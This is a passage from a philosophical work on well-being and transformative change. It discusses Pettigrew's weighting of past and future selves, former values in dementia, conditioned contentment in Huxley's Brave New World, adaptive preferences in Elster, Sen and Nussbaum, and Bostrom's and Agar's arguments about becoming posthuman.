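Pettigrew's own rule combines the standards. Pettigrew, who wrote the book while deciding whether to adopt a child, suggests that a person treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self chooses on behalf of them all. For each option, he takes the scores that the selves in that possible life would give it and works out a weighted average. (This requires that their scores be on a common scale, which Pettigrew thinks is achievable.)

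For the visitor, leave his past selves aside and let w be the weight on his present values, so that his later values have weight 1 − w. Staying gets 6 from both selves and therefore 6 overall. Changing gets:

2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

This is greater than 6 only if 7w is less than 3, so w has to be below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

| Weight on present values | Staying | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6 | 7.25 |
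| 3/7 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3/4 | 6 | 3.75 |

So if the visitor gives his two selves equal weight, he should stay. His later self's enthusiasm can outweigh his present dislike only if he gives that self more than half the weight.

### What fixes the weight

The arithmetic does not determine what w should be. Pettigrew thinks that rationality hardly constrains it, and that the few real constraints are closer to moral ones. A person has some obligation to give weight to each of his selves, unless that self's values are abhorrent. Beyond that, he may favour his present self, much as people favour their families, or divide the weights more evenly. Two visitors with identical scores could therefore set w at 0.4 and 0.6 and make opposite choices, and Pettigrew would not have to call either irrational.

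Equal weights make it too easy to give in, though they might look like the neutral choice. Suppose an activist has one past, one present and one future self. If she fights the oppression in her society, all three will rate the result at 4. If she gives up and learns to like it, the first two will rate the result at 2 and the last at 9. With equal weights, giving up wins with an average of about 4.3, compared with 4 for fighting. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. Ignoring any self that approves of oppression would deal with this case, but he thinks it wouldn't cover milder ones, where someone simply sells out.

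He suggests giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to one's present self, through shared memories and beliefs, similar values, or sacrifices that one self made for another. The connection through values is especially important for the visitor. If w were fixed at 3/4, the reformer could still make changing beat staying by making her residents more enthusiastic. If the altered self rated his life at 30, changing would beat staying for any w below 6/7. But a self with such extreme values would be further from the visitor's present self, so it would get less weight.

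Pettigrew says that these two effects balance out, but they do so only if the weight falls fast enough. If the altered self's score doubled each time its weight fell by a tenth, the reformer would eventually get her way. One could stipulate a steeper fall, but that would mean choosing the weights to fit the answer they were supposed to determine.

The weights also depend on when the person chooses. A visitor who puts 3/4 on his present values refuses the alteration, by 6 to 3.75. If someone alters him anyway and he again puts 3/4 on the values he has at the time, he approves of the alteration, by 7.25 to 6. This repeats the original disagreement between the human and the vampire. Pettigrew replies that a person choosing on behalf of a group has to consider the other members' interests, but not the weights they would assign if they were in charge. That is a reasonable answer about who may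 choose, but it doesn't show that the visitor's weights measure what is good for him better than his successor's do.

Vampires' immortality raises a further difficulty, because Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that every possible life contains the same number of selves. If each later self gets the same small weight, an endless series of contented vampire selves will outweigh any human objection. If all the later selves together get a fixed share, centuries of contentment count for no more than a week. Either way, the result depends largely on how we decide to count selves.

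### Former values in dementia

People with dementia sometimes stop caring about things that used to matter greatly to them, and their relatives have to decide which values to go by. In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), Andrew Franklin-Hall describes Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and is reasonably content in a care home. His children discover that he walks around the common areas half undressed and gets little privacy in his room. The staff don't worry, since he doesn't seem to mind, but he used to regard propriety and privacy as essential to a dignified life. Ms. Bell, who still lives in her own house, enjoys giving heirlooms to her neighbours, though she used to care a great deal about keeping them in the family.

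Both are doing fine by their present standards, but something is going wrong by their former ones. Unlike the visitor, they have already changed, so their old values are in danger of being ignored. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do for oneself partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, at least when earlier selves made sacrifices. He gives the example of a young woman whose grandmother gave up much of her own life to educate her, and who takes account of her dead grandmother's wish that she go to university. It seems reasonable to give similar weight to the hopes of one's own past self. But Pettigrew's rule is for a person who can set the weights himself. Mr. Amato probably can't, and if his children set them for him, their own embarrassment may influence the result.

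Rebecca Dresser thinks that only present interests count, and that it makes no sense to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of patients who can no longer care about them. Ronald Dworkin disagrees. He distinguishes an interest in pleasant experiences from "critical interests" in living well by one's own convictions. When someone no longer has a view of what makes his life as a whole good, Dworkin would rely on the view he used to hold. Agnieszka Jaworska also thinks former values can matter, but only at a later stage of the illness. If someone can still value particular things and say something about why they are good, she thinks others should follow his present values, even if he can't assess his life as a whole. In later work she requires only that he can still care about things. So Dworkin might side with Mr. Amato's children in a case where Jaworska sided with the contented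 patient.

Franklin-Hall doesn't think we have to side entirely with either standpoint. For each lost value, he asks whether the person can still understand what he used to care about and why. If he can, he is answerable for having given it up, and his present view replaces the old one. If he can't, he hasn't revised the value, and it remains his last genuine judgement on the matter. Ms. Bell might still understand why people keep heirlooms but have decided that she would rather see her friends enjoy hers. If she no longer grasps what they meant to her, her former wish to keep them still bears somewhat on her interests, though it doesn't automatically override her joy in giving them away.

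This is a better guide than asking only which attitude came later, because it distinguishes a change of mind from the loss of a mental capacity. By this test, the vampires' testimony would have more authority if they could still see the point of sunlight and family breakfasts and explain why they had given them up. But understanding an old value may not be enough when someone else has produced the new one. The reformer could let the visitor keep a full understanding of why he used to prefer his friends to strangers, but make him find those reasons unconvincing.

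## Huxley's citizens, conditioned to like their place

In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagines a state that shapes its citizens before they have any values, so it never has to persuade them to give up old ones. Nearly everyone there likes the life they get, so the adaptation claim is true of them. Most readers are appalled anyway, so they must be objecting to something other than a bad fit between the citizens and their lives.

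### How the World State makes its castes

Nobody in the World State gives birth. Technicians fertilise eggs in a London hatchery and grow the embryos in bottles on a slow conveyor, while planners work out how many people the state needs in each of its five castes. An egg meant for the two upper castes, the Alphas and Betas, grows into one person. Eggs meant for Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons go through Bokanovsky's Process, in which X-rays, chilling and alcohol make an egg divide into as many as ninety-six identical embryos.

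The staff then fit each body to its job. The lower the caste, the less oxygen they give the embryo, which stunts first the brain and then the skeleton. They move future tropical workers through alternating hot and cool tunnels and expose them to hard X-rays in the cool ones, so they emerge with a horror of cold. They half starve future rocket engineers whenever their bottles are the right way up, so as adults these engineers are truly happy only when standing on their heads.

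The hatchery then conditions the children's minds. Nurses let eight-month-old Delta babies crawl towards roses and picture books, and then set off sirens and electric shocks. After two hundred lessons, the children will hate flowers and books for life. Older children listen in their sleep to recorded voices praising their own caste. Young Betas learn that Alphas work too hard and that Epsilons are too stupid to read. They hear this 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months, nearly 47,000 times in all. The hatchery's Director explains that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny".

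Henry Foster, who works at the hatchery, tells his girlfriend Lenina that if she were an Epsilon she would be just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. He means to comfort her, but his remark implies that the castes' gladness is no better evidence of a good life than the gladness of Paul's vampires.

Even so, the conditioning doesn't quite fit everyone to their place. A few Alphas are restless, and lower-caste workers collect four tablets of soma, a mood-lifting drug, after work each day. Their need for a daily drug may cast doubt on whether they love their lives. But it is easier to see what else is wrong if we assume that a typical Epsilon really is content.

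### What Mond and the Savage say

Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe, defends the system to John the Savage, who grew up reading Shakespeare on a reservation in New Mexico. Mond says that people are safe and healthy and never want what they can't get. The lower castes do seven and a half hours of childishly simple work a day, and they like it. An Epsilon can make an Epsilon's sacrifices, he says, because "for him they aren't sacrifices".

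Mond supports this with two experiments. The Controllers settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas and left them to govern themselves. Everyone schemed to avoid the menial jobs, and within six years there was a civil war. After 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. In Ireland the Controllers cut the working day to four hours, which led to unrest and heavier use of soma. We have only Mond's word for these results, and they show less than he claims. The settlers of Cyprus had grown up as Alphas in a world where other people did the menial work, so their failure doesn't show that people with a different upbringing couldn't share that work.

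Mond also concedes that *Othello* is better than the feelies, films that the audience can feel as well as watch. He bans a biology paper for suggesting that life has some purpose beyond well-being, such as the enlargement of knowledge, although he thinks this is quite possibly true. As a young man he gave up real physics to become a Controller, and he sometimes regrets it. He thinks these sacrifices are necessary for happiness and stability.

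John answers that pleasant vices degrade the citizens. Mond asks what position they have fallen from, since they are perfect by the state's standards. He adds that one can't judge a game by another game's rules. John replies with Shakespeare's line that value "dwells not in particular will" but belongs partly to the thing itself. This is the central dispute between objective and subjective theories of welfare, and Mond dismisses John's side without an argument.

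John tells Mond he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to typhoid, hunger and constant fear, and John says he claims them all. John's preference is a good reason for him not to live in London. He is like the visitor, who would score 2 in the settlement if he moved there unaltered. But it doesn't show that an Epsilon would be better off with the life John chooses. When John throws away some Deltas' soma and tells them they are free, they attack him.

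In a later foreword, Huxley said the book's most serious defect was that it gave John only two alternatives, an insane life in utopia or a primitive one in a village. Readers don't have to accept that choice, since they can reject the World State and still want some of what it offers, such as vaccines.

### Four things that might be wrong

Critics of the World State could be objecting to any of several faults. One way to separate these faults is to imagine the same society without one of them.

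People may object to Huxley's state because its pleasures are shallow, but most would still object to the conditioning if the pleasures were deeper. In the novel, the citizens spend their evenings on casual sex, elaborate varieties of golf and films about helicopters. Suppose instead that the state produced one caste of string players who love Beethoven and another of gardeners who know every plant in their care, and let everyone have lifelong friends. Some readers might happily move there. But the nurses would still give babies electric shocks, now to stop them from ever wanting to do anything except play the violin.

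Perhaps the state has closed off better lives. With enough oxygen, an Epsilon embryo would have grown an ordinary brain. Someone who deliberately starved a healthy foetus of oxygen would do the child a grave injury, and it would be no excuse that the child turned out cheerful. To remove this fault, suppose that the state uses only eggs that could never have become anything but Epsilons, and that it neither withholds oxygen nor gives shocks. No Epsilon has now lost a better life, and the complaint on the Epsilons' behalf becomes much weaker. What remains is mostly unease about the decision to make such people at all. (Whether anyone may create individuals for service is a separate question.)

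This objection has limits even in Huxley's version. An Epsilon twin can complain about the lack of oxygen but hardly about Bokanovsky's Process, since he would probably not have existed without it (the non-identity problem). Mond also says that the lower castes are happier than the Alphas. If he is right, the embryo lost an Alpha's intelligence but gained happiness, so anyone making the objection has to explain why the lost life was better.

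Perhaps the fault is that other people shaped the citizens for their own ends. The state used to condition the lower castes to love flowers so that they would travel to the countryside and use the transport system. But flowers are free, and a love of nature "keeps no factories busy", so the state began conditioning them to hate the country and love country sports that require expensive equipment. Nobody seems to have asked which would be better for them. Mond does say that he keeps working hours long for the workers' own sake, though he adds that he also has stability to think of.

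Lives like the Epsilons' could also arise without planners. In an isolated valley where the soil lacks some mineral, children might grow up with stunted minds and learn from local custom to love simple work. Nobody designed this, profits from it or has wronged the villagers, who are as content as Epsilons. Yet a doctor who arrived with the mineral would have a strong reason to offer it to pregnant women, however content the villagers were. So we can object to such lives even when there are no rulers to blame. A selfish planner does give us a reason to suspect that the lives he designs are poor, because he can stop improving them once they serve his purpose, but his motives don't themselves make those lives worse.

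Finally, the citizens might object if they understood their conditioning. Suppose, then, that the state tells all of them on their eighteenth birthday exactly how it made them and what they might have become, and they all say they are glad. Henry comes close to this in the novel. He explains the oxygen shortage to students with relish and has no complaints. His approval reassures hardly anyone, because the conditioning could have produced it whatever his life was like.

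An Epsilon couldn't follow the explanation without something like an Alpha's mind, and Mond says that an Alpha would go mad doing Epsilon work. But the Alpha's reaction would show only that the work doesn't suit an Alpha. Inferring that it is bad for an Epsilon commits the conditional fallacy, because giving the Epsilon understanding changes the being whose good is in question.

So every variant except perhaps the one with the limited eggs leaves a serious objection standing. The other faults may still matter, just as each break matters to a man with two broken legs, even though mending only one won't let him walk. A fairer test also adds the faults to an ordinary society one at a time. Shallow pleasures are already common, and few people think them scandalous. Parents who bring up a son to want the family shop are partly serving their own ends, which seems regrettable but not monstrous.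 Many people like things that they would like less if they knew more. But deliberately damaging a healthy foetus would be a serious wrong in any society. This suggests that closing off better lives is the main fault, and that the planners' motives turn what might have been a misfortune into an injustice.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster examined how people come to want only what they can get. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. If he believes this, he has made a mistake. But he might instead stop wanting them, which involves no mistake and leaves him with no unsatisfied desire. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. Elster found this hard to accept, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them.

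Philosophers now call such a desire an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the fox adapts unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately change what they want. A Stoic who trains himself not to care about wealth may end up with the same desires as a poor man who has stopped hoping for it, but the Stoic chose them.

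Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster doesn't adequately explain why. Colburn argues that adaptation involves covert influence. The person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference, so she can't have decided on it for herself. Character planning can use covert methods without this defect. Someone who has failed to stop wanting cigarettes might ask an expert to change her desires by tricks she won't notice, but she would still have made the decision to change them openly.

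David Zimmerman worries that Elster's distinction makes character planning look too benign. A prisoner serving a life sentence might set out to stop wanting to see the sea. He does this knowingly, so he seems to count as a character planner, yet his situation is troubling. Colburn allows that something may still be wrong with such a situation.

Covertness doesn't fully explain what is wrong in Huxley's London either. Lenina remembers waking at night as a child and hearing the voice tell her that even Epsilons are useful. She knows where the idea came from, yet years later she still repeats it to Bernard as if it settled an argument. Colburn can accept this, because he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is enough.

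The Epsilons also differ from the fox because they never wanted what they lack. Elster used reversibility to help distinguish adaptation from learning. If the fox wanted the grapes again once he could reach them, his indifference would have depended only on their being out of reach. A Delta would still hate books if he had access to a library. By this test his preference looks more like something he has learned, but that hardly makes it less worrying.

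### Contentment among the deprived

Real people also adapt to bad conditions. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people deprived for a long time learn to want little, because constant regret would be unbearable. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, though there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to expect better.

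Sen and Nussbaum conclude that satisfaction is a poor measure of how people are doing. Their capability approach measures what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well, read or move about safely. On this approach, a preference is suspect when limited options have produced it and it is for something worse. The second condition matters because it doesn't depend on whether the preference was formed consciously.

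Critics reply that this lets outsiders dismiss what poor women say about their own lives. Begon tries to answer them by distinguishing preferences that are a bad guide to a person's interests from preferences that are a bad guide to what she is entitled to. A woman who is bored by politics may reasonably be content without a vote, but she is still entitled to one. *Disability, rationality, and justice* uses the same distinction and holds that both kinds of preference lack autonomy, but that only those that mislead about well-being are irrational. The distinction lets us say that the World State owes Epsilons an education without first proving that they are wrong about their own happiness, but it doesn't settle whether an education would be good for them.

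The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes the critics' case for disabled people who say that their lives go well. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), she argues that disability is "in no way a sub-optimal feature", though having a disability may be a harm in a restricted sense. She thinks that Elster's test disqualifies too many preferences, since few of anyone's preferences meet his standards of rationality. Nussbaum's and Sen's test requires a prior judgement that disability is worse. So anyone who uses it to discount disabled people's contentment is already assuming that disability is worse, which their testimony gives us reason to doubt.

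If disability isn't a worse way to be, it is less clear why it is wrong for the hatchery to starve embryos of oxygen. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that Barnes can't explain their conviction that causing disability is impermissible. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes answers that they badly misconstrue her view and neglect the special problems of evidence in discussions of disability. Either way, she needn't approve of the hatchery, because one can object to interfering with someone's body and education for the sake of cheap labour without thinking that the resulting body is defective.

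Disabled people's testimony also deserves more weight than the Betas'. Disabled people often say they are content even though their societies keep telling them that disability is a tragedy, while Betas say they are glad to be Betas after hearing it nearly 47,000 times.

### Why a bad origin isn't enough

Someone instilled the Epsilons' preferences in them, but that alone is not a reason to reject those preferences, because every preference has causes. John loves danger and self-denial because he grew up among people who practised both and had little to read except Shakespeare. Mond remarks that people believe things because of their conditioning, and that everyone goes through life inside a bottle, though an Alpha's is large. If outside causes made a preference worthless, John's love of freedom and the reader's dislike of castes would be worthless too.

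Adapting to limited options isn't always bad. A dancer with a ruined knee may come to love teaching, and most people want careers that are roughly within their reach. Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the good ones are those the person endorses on reflection, as the former dancer can endorse her new life. He grants that not just any reflection will do, since people can endorse foolish things, but he thinks that requiring full information would be too much, for the reasons Sobel and Rosati gave.

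This works well for the dancer and badly for the World State. A Beta who reflects will probably endorse being a Beta, because her lessons taught her to, while an Epsilon may be unable to reflect on it at all. Bruckner could say that repeating a slogan isn't reflection. That seems right, but he would then need to explain how independent of one's upbringing reflection must be.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* proposes a different condition, that some of these preferences involve an error in reasoning in which the person changes the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. The fox, for example, used to call grapes sour when they tasted sharp and now calls them sour when they hang too high. This explains what is wrong with the fox's reasoning, but a heat-loving miner makes no such error, because he likes heat and the mine is hot.

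Dale Dorsey concludes that focusing on adaptation is a mistake. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. The imagined valley supports his view, because the doctor there is troubled by what the villagers are missing and would be just as troubled if their contentment were inborn.

The origin of a preference still matters as evidence. If a man tries two jobs and prefers one, his preference gives us some reason to think that job suits him better, because he could have preferred the other. The hatchery can make people like whatever job it assigns them, so their liking it is no evidence that the state chose well. That doesn't show that the state chose badly, which we can learn only by looking at the lives its citizens lead.

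### How well is the Epsilon doing?

Hedonists should say that a contented Epsilon is doing very well. His work doesn't tire him and he enjoys his evenings. If Mond is right about who is happiest, the state benefited him by making him an Epsilon rather than an Alpha. Hedonists can still condemn particular methods, such as the electric shocks, but only for the pain they cause. Mill would add that the Epsilon's pleasures are of a lower quality, since judges who know both Shakespeare and the feelies, including Mond, prefer Shakespeare.

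On a simple desire theory, who is better off depends on how desires are counted. Suppose an Epsilon has ten desires and satisfies them all, while an Alpha has a hundred and satisfies seventy. If the share of satisfied desires is what counts, the Epsilon does better, by 100 per cent to 70. If each satisfied desire adds a point and each frustrated one subtracts a point, the Alpha does better, by 40 to 10. The state can therefore raise people's welfare by removing their desires if welfare depends on the share satisfied, but this does not always work if welfare is the points total.

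Railton's fully informed adviser probably wouldn't want a different life for the Epsilon. This adviser, Epsilon-Plus, is the Epsilon himself with full information. He would consider what he would want to want if he were in the place of an adult with that brain and those tastes, and he might well choose light work and soma. He would be advising someone the state had already damaged. If he could advise the embryo instead, he would presumably ask for more oxygen, but he would then have to decide what to want for a being with almost no tastes to guide him.

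Objective list theorists have to weigh the knowledge, achievement and perhaps friendship that the Epsilon lacks against his pleasure. Suppose the same embryo would score 8 for pleasure as an Epsilon and 6 as an Alpha, and 1 and 7 for everything else on the list. If each point for the other goods is worth k points of pleasure, the Epsilon's life is worth 8 + k and the Alpha's is worth 6 + 7k. Making him an Epsilon harmed him only if k is more than one third. (A list theorist who accepts a strict resonance constraint can't count goods that the Epsilon is unable to care about, and would agree with the hedonist much more often.)

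Perfectionists have the strongest complaint, since the state has prevented a human being from developing human capacities. But their complaint weakens if the eggs could only have become Epsilons, as it did for the reformer's deeply altered residents.

Most of these theories have different implications for an embryo and for an adult. Once a lack of oxygen has stunted an Epsilon's development, nobody can give him an Alpha's life, and a hard job or the works of Shakespeare would probably make him worse off. The Deltas whose soma John threw away had some reason to be angry with him. So a reformer who took over from Mond might stop making Epsilons at once but, for their own good, let the existing ones keep their simple work and evening soma.

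## Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher and prominent advocate of radical human enhancement Nick Bostrom (2008) defends enhancements that would give adults abilities no human being has ever had. This is almost the reverse of the hatchery in *Brave New World*, which leaves an Epsilon less capable than the embryo could have become, without its consent. Bostrom recognises that enhanced beings might have excellent lives even if becoming like them would not be good for us, so he argues separately that becoming posthuman could be good for us.

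### Two theses

Bostrom starts with three general capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding well to people and events). He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of these capacities far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. This definition seems broad enough to include Elina Makropulos, who stayed fit for three centuries.

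He then defends two theses. The first, which we can call the being thesis, is that some possible posthuman lives would be very good for those who lived them. The second, the becoming thesis, is that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. Bostrom accepts that other posthuman lives would be horrible and that some people might have nothing to gain. He also sets aside whether the technology is possible, what it would cost and what it would do to society. Applied to the settlement, the being thesis is that an altered resident could score 9, and the becoming thesis is that the visitor could gain by turning into one.

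Bostrom supports the being thesis by arguing that people already want more of all three capacities. In one survey he cites, only 27 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. The restrictions can't have made a long life more attractive, so Bostrom distrusts what people say about it and pays more attention to what they do. He also considers the people best placed to judge. Very old people in fair health overwhelmingly choose to keep living, and gifted musicians seem to him at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. He infers that further gains wouldn't suddenly become worthless once they exceeded the human range.

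This is Mill's appeal to experienced judges, and it works better for age than for talent. A healthy woman of ninety who wants another year is asking for more of a life she already knows. A musician's eagerness may just be the love of music that first made her practise, as Bostrom concedes in a note. And even if gains don't stop at the edge of the human range, they could fade further out, just as someone who has always preferred a warmer bath may not like one at 60 degrees.

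Bostrom also argues that there are far more possible ways of living with posthuman capacities than with human ones, so it would be surprising if the human ones included all the best. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that such a vast region probably contains great riches.

The number of possible posthuman lives makes it likely that some are very good, but it gives much less help to someone deciding whether to change. Suppose a valley has 100 places to live, 10 of them excellent, and the land beyond has 10,000, of which 100 are excellent. There are ten times as many excellent places outside, but a family settling at random would have a 10 per cent chance of finding one inside the valley and a 1 per cent chance outside.

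Bostrom doesn't present any of this as proof. He notes that even if value depends on what we would value under ideal conditions, as in Lewis's formula, today's best judges are not ideally informed and could be wrong.

### Haydn and Joe Bloggs

Suppose that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, and that Bloggs agrees, judging by his own standards. Bostrom points out that becoming Haydn, or some modern equivalent, still might not be good for Bloggs. Aristotle said much the same about becoming a god, but in Bostrom's example Bloggs can't complain that his life is being judged by an alien standard. If becoming Haydn would be bad for him, something else must explain why, and Bostrom looks for the explanation in identity, commitments and ways of life.

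To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and whole personality. If these make him who he is, he wouldn't be there to enjoy composing. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman needn't be like this. He imagines a scientist permanently disabling the ageing processes in his body tonight while he sleeps. He might worry that the procedure would go wrong and kill him, but not that he would cease to exist if it succeeded.

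Large changes to a person's intellect or emotions are less clear. Bostrom thinks the case for saying that she keeps her identity is strongest if they meet seven conditions:

- (a) The changes add new capacities or improve old ones, without sacrificing any.
- (b) They happen gradually, over a long period.
- (c) She freely and competently chooses each step.
- (d) The new capacities don't prevent her from exercising the old ones from time to time.
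- (e) She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- (f) She keeps many of her personal relationships and social connections.
- (g) The transformation fits the story of her life and her conception of herself.

Bostrom thinks a person could become posthuman in a way that met all seven conditions, and that failing some of them needn't be serious. He says we shouldn't hold technological changes to a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

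The conditions would allow the composer who wants more hours in the day to give up sleep. They count heavily against the reformer's plan for the visitor, because the visitor would lose his capacity for special attachment to his friends, and probably the friendships too. So the becoming thesis could be true and still give the reformer very little help.

Bostrom's own story of a transformation raises some doubt about condition (f). In its early stages, your knee stops hurting, you concentrate better, and you take up the saxophone instead of watching television for four hours a day. You also stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and find new friends who discuss things that now seem more important. Bostrom says that your life has improved by any reasonable criteria. Your old friends might disagree, and your abilities are still within the normal human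 range at this point. By your 170th birthday, you speak a language that expresses thoughts unenhanced people can't have. Bostrom could have told a story in which everyone at the pub changed together, but his version suggests that a large gain in intellect can weaken old relationships even if nobody intends it to.

### Growing up

Bostrom's main argument about identity compares becoming posthuman with growing up. You now have vastly greater mental abilities than you had as a baby, though you have lost a few, such as the ability to learn a language without an accent. On a generous account of identity, you kept your identity as you grew up, and you could keep it through an equally large change into a posthuman. On a strict account, you might lose it by becoming posthuman, but then you also lost it by growing up, and nobody thinks that was bad for you. Bostrom concludes that on either account,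 identity gives you no reason to refuse to become posthuman.

Bostrom makes a similar argument against Walter Glannon, who claimed that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and intentions couldn't connect its distant stages. Bostrom replies that if this were a good reason, small children would be better off not growing up.

The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a break in identity is enough to make a change bad. But an adult has much more to lose than a child, as the debate over Williams's aims condition showed.

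Bostrom also claims that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. No doubt we would, but if people normally turned into contented Betas at forty, they would presumably also feel sorry for anyone who didn't.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2012) suspects that the comparison relies on a hidden purpose in nature, because if posthumans are the adults, then we are unfinished. In *Reinventing Cockaigne*, he likens it to the alchemists' belief that base metal yearns to become gold, just as an acorn strives to become an oak. This is a fair complaint about Bostrom's title, but his argument about identity doesn't need such a purpose, since it compares only how much a person changes in growing up and in becoming posthuman. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom denies that being part of human nature is any reason to think something good.

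### Mrs Bloggs and the clover

Bloggs's commitments might also make it bad for him to become posthuman. Suppose he is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her most central wishes, and one of these is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might then be bad for Bloggs overall, even if it gave him a longer life and a better understanding of the world. But Bostrom treats this as a special case. He says most people could still honour their commitments as posthumans, and would often do so more reliably.

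That seems right about finishing a novel or paying for a daughter's education. Relationships are a harder case because they involve more than meeting obligations. An enhanced father could come to every birthday party and help with every exam while finding his daughter's conversation as slow as a toddler's. He would break no promise, but he may have wanted to keep enjoying her company. Bloggs is unusual in having a wife who forbids the change, but many people have someone whose company they could stop enjoying in this way.

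The remaining explanation is that a life can be good for a human being only as part of a human way of life. It wouldn't be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, or for a fly to start living like a raven. A thriving clover is doing just as well as a thriving rhododendron. Perhaps, then, it is good for posthumans to be posthuman but not for humans to become posthuman.

Bostrom answers that a person, unlike a plant, has interests in a literal sense. A clover needs water only in the way a clock needs winding. A person's interests may depend partly on what she is interested in, or would be interested in under certain conditions. So we can make sense of the claim that becoming posthuman would be good for her, even if we can't make sense of the corresponding claim about a clover.

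This is a good answer to the analogy, but like the resonance constraint it leaves open which conditions count. If the only conditions are information and careful thought, becoming posthuman will be in some people's interests but not in others'. Bostrom can accept this, because the becoming thesis allows exceptions. But his evidence is that most people want long lives, sharp minds and more enjoyment, which doesn't show that most of them would want a radically different life.

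He also argues that many human interests give us no reason to stay human. A farmer has reason to tend her crops, but that is no reason to remain a farmer. Likewise, needing sleep gives people reason to sleep, but not to avoid becoming someone who doesn't need it. Bostrom contrasts such interests with categorical ones, which do give a person reason not to lose them. The visitor seems to have interests of both kinds. He might happily give up both rest and his need for it. But it wouldn't reassure him to hear that he won't miss his friends once he has stopped caring about them, because he objects to no longer caring.

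Human nature might give everyone a categorical interest in remaining human. Bostrom considers the view, which he traces to Aristotle, that a human being's purpose is to develop and exercise reason, and replies that posthumans could do this at least as well as we can. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, reports Susan Levin's objection to appeals of this sort. For the ancients, an ideal was a guide that people could approach but never reach, and a man who achieved the ceaseless contemplation of Aristotle's god would no longer be human. Levin gives good reason to doubt that Aristotle would have sided with Bostrom. But anyone who defends human limits by appealing to reason still has to explain why a rational animal shouldn't want to reason better.

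### A society built for posthumans

Because a single posthuman might be desperately lonely, Bostrom stipulates that his claims are about a society of posthumans. He assumes that this society suits its posthuman members much as ours suits us, and that it offers them similar opportunities. Some ordinary humans may live there too. He uses the stipulation to limit his claims, not to predict that such a society will exist, but he admits that claims about a bizarre and very unlikely society would be of little interest.

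The reformer alters the inhabitants to fit their surroundings, whereas Bostrom assumes surroundings that already fit the inhabitants. To see how much depends on this, suppose again that an adapted being scores 9 in surroundings that suit it and 1 in an ordinary town, and that someone who now scores 6 is deciding whether to change. If p is the chance that a suitable society will be there for him, he can expect:

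9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

This is more than 6 only if p is above 5/8. At even odds he can expect 5 and should stay as he is. Without the stipulation, the being thesis still holds, because some possible posthuman would still have a very good life. The becoming thesis also holds as Bostrom words it, because he says only that the change *could* be good for most people. But neither thesis would then justify advising anyone to change before a suitable society exists.

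Some enhancements depend on the stipulation much more than others. A woman who stops ageing can manage quite well in an ordinary town, although she will outlive any friends who don't do the same. Someone who invents an art form for new senses will need an audience that has those senses too.

The stipulation is also hard to reconcile with conditions (b) and (f). Someone who changes gradually and keeps her old relationships may spend decades among people who resemble her former self, in a society built for them. This problem disappears if everyone changes at the same pace, but then anyone who would rather not change ends up in a world designed for other people, like the unaltered visitor in the settlement. Bostrom counts this sort of loss as a social consequence, and he has set social consequences aside.

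### Agar and the human scale

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar endorses moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, and rejects anything that greatly exceeds them. An intellect far beyond Einstein's would clearly be excessive, as would a lifespan far beyond that of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) explains that Agar contrasts two ideals of enhancement. The objective ideal, which he finds in writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Max More, measures an enhancement by how far it increases a capacity. Agar's own anthropocentric ideal judges the result by human standards.

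In a chapter of *Truly Human Enhancement* on what interest we have in superhuman feats, Agar discusses marathons. He connects the value of such feats with our ability to simulate them, that is, to imagine performing them ourselves. A spectator who has once run for a bus has some idea of how hard the last mile is for a champion. She has much less idea of what it is like to finish the course in forty minutes on engineered legs, and may reasonably find that run less interesting, although it is faster.

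Agar holds that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another, a view that resembles variabilism about welfare. Posthumans could then be right to love their own art while we are right to prefer ours. If so, Bostrom's being thesis might be true by posthuman standards and still give us no reason to become posthuman.

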